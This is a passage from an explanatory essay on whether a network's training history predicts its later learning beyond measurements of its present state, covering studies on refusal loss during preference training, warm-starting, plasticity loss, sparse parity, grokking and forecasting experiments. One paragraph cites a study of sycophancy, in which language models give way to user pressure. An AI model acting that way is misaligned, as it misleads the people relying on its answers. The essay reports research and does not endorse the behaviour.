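Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, looked for the same effect in ordinary language-model training. They made six copies of a partly trained OLMo-2-1B, which had been trained on 49 billion tokens, and trained each copy on another 500 million tokens from a different source. One source was ordinary web text. Another was safety text, with harmful requests, unsafe draft answers and critiques of them. All six copies then had the same instruction training, part of which taught them to refuse harmful requests, and then the same preference training, which did not reward refusal. The table gives average refusal rates over three sets of harmful requests, and includes a copy that skipped the extra text.

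| Last text before instruction training | Refusal after instruction training | Points lost in preference training |
|---|---|---|
| No extra text | 87.6% | 37.8 |
| Web text | 89.5% | 32.2 |
| Safety text | 88.2% | 24.0 |

The web and safety copies also scored within about a point of each other on general ability and on following instructions. Someone who knew only that the two behaved alike would do best to forecast a loss of 28.1 points for both, and would be off by 4.1 points each time. Knowing which source of text each copy was trained on last removes that error. The copies diverged in the same way when Lu and colleagues used reinforcement learning on arithmetic instead. They learned to find greatest common divisors equally well, but the web copy lost 16.9 points of refusal and the safety copy lost 6.1.

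The order of the training text also mattered. Two more copies were trained on the same web and safety texts in opposite orders. The copy trained on the safety text last lost about 21 points in preference training, and the copy trained on it first lost about 36.

Lu and colleagues looked for a present variable that would explain the difference and did not find one. Preference training moved the weights of the web and safety copies by nearly the same amount. The copies' activations along a direction associated with refusal did not clearly separate them either, although this check used only one random seed. The weights must differ in some way that matters, but nobody has identified it. The copies' behaviour also matched only approximately. With three seeds per copy, the lack of a significant difference does not establish equality, and the safety copy was already slightly weaker on general ability.

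Other studies have found variables in the present network that carry some of the missing information. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) reports attempts to predict on which questions a fully trained model will give way to pressure, using an earlier model from the same base. Adding the earlier model's activations to its behaviour usually improved the predictions. The activations helped little when the earlier model was the last stage before the final one, because its behaviour already matched the final model's.

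The outcome also depends on the kind of further training. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) reports that when models that had repeatedly practised the same worked solutions began training on answers alone, their loss on the next batch more than doubled after one update, while the loss of the other models fell. Instruction training caused no such jump. The practised models' outputs were already different: they gave the original model's preferred next word a probability of 0.66 to 0.69, compared with 0.58 for the models that lasted. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) reports that coarse measures of behaviour can miss changes. After a small disturbance, a run can keep a similar loss and overall accuracy even though most of its individual predictions and generated texts have changed.

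### Starting from an earlier solution

Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, found that when new data arrives, continuing to train an existing network (a warm start) often gives a worse network than starting again from random weights. They trained an 18-layer image-recognition network on half of a data set until it converged, and then on all of it. They compared it with a network trained on all the data from random weights. Both fitted the training images equally well, but the warm-started network was less accurate on new images. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 51.7% with plain gradient descent, compared with 56.2% for the fresh network. With the Adam optimizer, it was 74.4%, compared with 78.0%. Even a few passes through the first half of the data lowered accuracy somewhat.

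These networks matched only in their performance on the training data. Accuracy on new images is part of present behaviour, so anyone can measure the final difference by testing the networks. Predicting that difference at the start of the second stage is harder. Ash and Adams found that new images then produced much larger gradients than images the network had already learned. A forecaster can measure this imbalance without a log by using the network's present errors to identify which images it has learned. But Ash and Adams did not test how well the imbalance predicts the final difference. They also found that warm-started networks tended to do better when their final weights differed more from their starting weights, but making this comparison again requires a saved copy of the starting weights.

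Their remedy is to multiply all the weights by a number between 0 and 1 before the second stage and add a little noise. In a network of rectified linear units without bias terms or batch normalisation, shrinking the weights leaves every answer unchanged. Halving the weights of a three-layer network, for example, divides all the outputs by eight, so the highest-scoring label stays the same. The remedy largely closed the gap, so at least part of the harm came from properties of the weights that can change without changing the network's answers.

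Warm starting did little harm to logistic regression. Its loss surface has a single lowest level, so the starting point has little influence on where training ends.

### Networks that learn less and less

A network that trains on one task after another may gradually lose its ability to learn new ones. In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2023) showed that this loss of plasticity can be severe on a sequence of thousands of tasks built from ImageNet photographs. They published further work on it in *Nature* in 2024. Such experiments typically compare how well a network learns late tasks with how well it learned early ones. They do not match the outputs or features of an old network to those of a new one.

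Researchers have proposed several properties of the current network as causes of plasticity loss, including large weights, changes in the curvature of the loss and units that have stopped responding. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) cites work on some of these and on a collapse in the spectrum of curvature. Comparing networks' outputs can miss unresponsive units. Suppose 40 of a network's 100 rectified linear units output zero for every training input. Another network could give the same outputs with 40 units that respond but have outgoing weights of zero. Gradient descent can put the second network's spare units to use, but it cannot change the first network's silent units while they stay silent. Counting silent units on a sample of inputs distinguishes the two networks without their training history.

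Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, combines gradient descent with resetting a few selected units to new starting values. Its success suggests that the state of individual units matters, although a reset changes several of the proposed causes at once. Hofmann and Mäder point out that this research does not test whether a summary of the training path would predict later learning better than the proposed diagnostics.

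### Progress that the loss does not show

A network may also appear to learn nothing while its weights move steadily towards a solution. In the sparse parity task, the input is a list of random bits, and the label depends on whether the number of ones among a few of them is odd. If three bits matter, a network that has found two of them still does no better than guessing, because the third is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The loss therefore stays flat for a long time and then drops abruptly.

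*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak et al., 2022) argues that gradient descent makes steady progress toward the relevant bits rather than finding them by random search. On average, the gradient is slightly different for the relevant bits than for the others, and training gradually amplifies this difference. A quantity that tracks such hidden growth is called a progress measure, a concept that *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) traces to Barak and colleagues' work.

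A progress measure can replace a log of a run's history. As a simplified example, suppose the hidden quantity starts at 1/128, doubles every 1,000 steps and makes the loss drop when it reaches 1. If the quantity is now 1/2 in one run and 1/64 in another, the loss will drop in 1,000 steps in the first and 6,000 in the second. Both losses have been perfectly flat so far, so past losses can't distinguish the runs. Measuring the hidden quantity now would distinguish them, as would calculating it from a log of its starting value and the number of steps taken.

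Grokking is a similar delayed jump. A small network learns its training examples early, performs badly on new ones for a long time, and then quickly begins to generalise. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied small transformers that learned modular addition, the kind of arithmetic in which nine o'clock plus five hours is two o'clock. They found that the trained network turns numbers into angles and adds them as rotations around a circle. They used measures based on this algorithm to divide training into three phases. The network first memorises the examples, then gradually builds the circuit for adding angles, and finally removes the memorised answers. Most of the circuit forms before accuracy on new examples jumps.

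In grokking, a description in terms of circuits contains information about the coming jump that the loss omits. But Barez and colleagues point out that researchers usually derive a progress measure from the finished network and then apply it to earlier checkpoints. In a first run, the measure can therefore explain the jump only afterwards. Using it to forecast a jump in a new run means assuming that the new run will learn the same algorithm. The theory of grokking has made some predictions in advance. One account describes a competition between memorising and generalising circuits under weight decay. Researchers used it to predict "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised returns to memorising when it trains further on too few examples, and they later observed this. Controlling the size of the starting weights can also cause or prevent grokking, so weight norm is another variable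 to measure.

### History against a careful measurement of the present

Hofmann and Mäder compared the two sources of information directly. They trained 36 small networks on sequences of 12 short tasks. Some networks repeated three tasks, some had a new task each time, and some alternated between conflicting tasks. All then trained on the same final task. At four points during that task, Hofmann and Mäder copied each network, trained the copy on a new task for 100 updates and recorded the average fall in loss.

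Hofmann and Mäder then tried to forecast that drop. One forecaster used 748 measurements of the present network, including weight norms, gradients, activation statistics and the effect of a single trial update. A second used the same measurements plus a compact summary of the training history. Adding the summary made the error 21.4% larger on average, with a 90% interval from 91.9% larger to 8.1% smaller. They had decided in advance to require a reduction of at least 10%. A simpler, more constrained summary made almost no difference.

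A null result is uninformative if the short training test cannot detect real differences, so the study also included a control that rescaled some units' incoming and outgoing weights without changing the network's outputs. The first version of the control fell short of the study's standard. In a second version with stronger rescaling, the test detected the change, and did so more clearly as the rescaling grew stronger.

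The result is still weak evidence. It rests on six test networks, and Hofmann and Mäder estimate that reliably detecting a 10% improvement would take 195 to 276. The forecaster without history was also poor. Its typical error was 1.33 times the spread of the responses in the networks used for fitting, so if the test networks varied about as much, always guessing the average response would have done better. The effect of adding history to a forecaster that fails on new networks is little evidence of how much history would help a good one.

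In a second study, Hofmann and Mäder forecast the final error of 1,560 training runs. After 12 of up to 240 passes through the data, a forecasting model given the run's history had 30.3% less error than using the current validation error as the forecast. After 48 passes, the errors of the two methods were indistinguishable. The current validation error is a single number, so early in a run it leaves out much, as the total loss did in the example with fast and slow modes. Hofmann and Mäder suggest that history helps while the present state is not yet informative about the outcome. They proposed this after seeing the results, and they make no claim about language models.

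### Testing whether a feature description is closed

The experiments so far matched networks on outputs, accuracy or loss, or used a large set of measurements. To test a list of features, a researcher would first have to choose a feature dictionary, a set of texts, and whether the list records only which features exist or also their strengths. All the networks should share one dictionary, since separate dictionaries can differ even for the same network. Sharing a dictionary is easier if the networks branch from a common checkpoint, as in Lu and colleagues' experiment.

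The researcher would then give the branches different histories and keep pairs whose feature descriptions agree. A sensible standard for agreement is that the descriptions of two networks with different histories differ no more than those of two networks with the same history and different random seeds. Next, the researcher would clear the optimizer's stored variables and train copies of both networks on the same batches in the same order. The experiment needs several kinds of further training, because a difference may appear under only some of them. Rescaling some units can serve as a control if it leaves the description unchanged but affects further training.

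If both networks in a pair have exactly the same description, a forecaster given only the features must make the same prediction for both. If their responses to further training then differ consistently with their histories, history adds information. Interpreting this result requires a third forecaster, which is given the features and extra measurements of the present weights.

| Does adding history help? | Do extra present measurements help? | Likely interpretation |
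|---|---|---|
| No | No | The features may be a closed description for this kind of training |
| Yes | Yes | The features omit something, and history reveals part of it |
| No | Yes | The features omit something that this history does not reveal |
| Yes | No | The features omit something that the extra measurements also miss, or that the forecaster cannot extract |

The third row is the neural-network version of the coin chain, so comparing only the first two forecasters could make an incomplete description look closed. The test should also score forecasts on types of history absent from the fitting data, because otherwise a forecaster may just learn the average outcome for each type.

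No published study appears to have run this test on a language model with a dictionary of features. Lu and colleagues come closest. They matched behaviour and also checked the refusal direction, which amounts to a description with a single feature. The web and safety copies looked alike on that feature, but then lost different amounts of refusal. If that check holds up with more seeds, this one-feature description is not closed. A dictionary with thousands of features might still contain the difference.

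The test would take many runs on a fully trained model. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, the safety copy's advantage was 9.1 points when the extra text made up about 1% of earlier training, 3.0 points at 0.1%, and about 0.5 points at 0.0125%, after four trillion tokens. At 0.1%, the advantage varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 4.5 points. Detecting an average advantage of 3.0 points would therefore take roughly 20 pairs of runs, and detecting 0.5 points would take more than 600 if the variation stayed the same.
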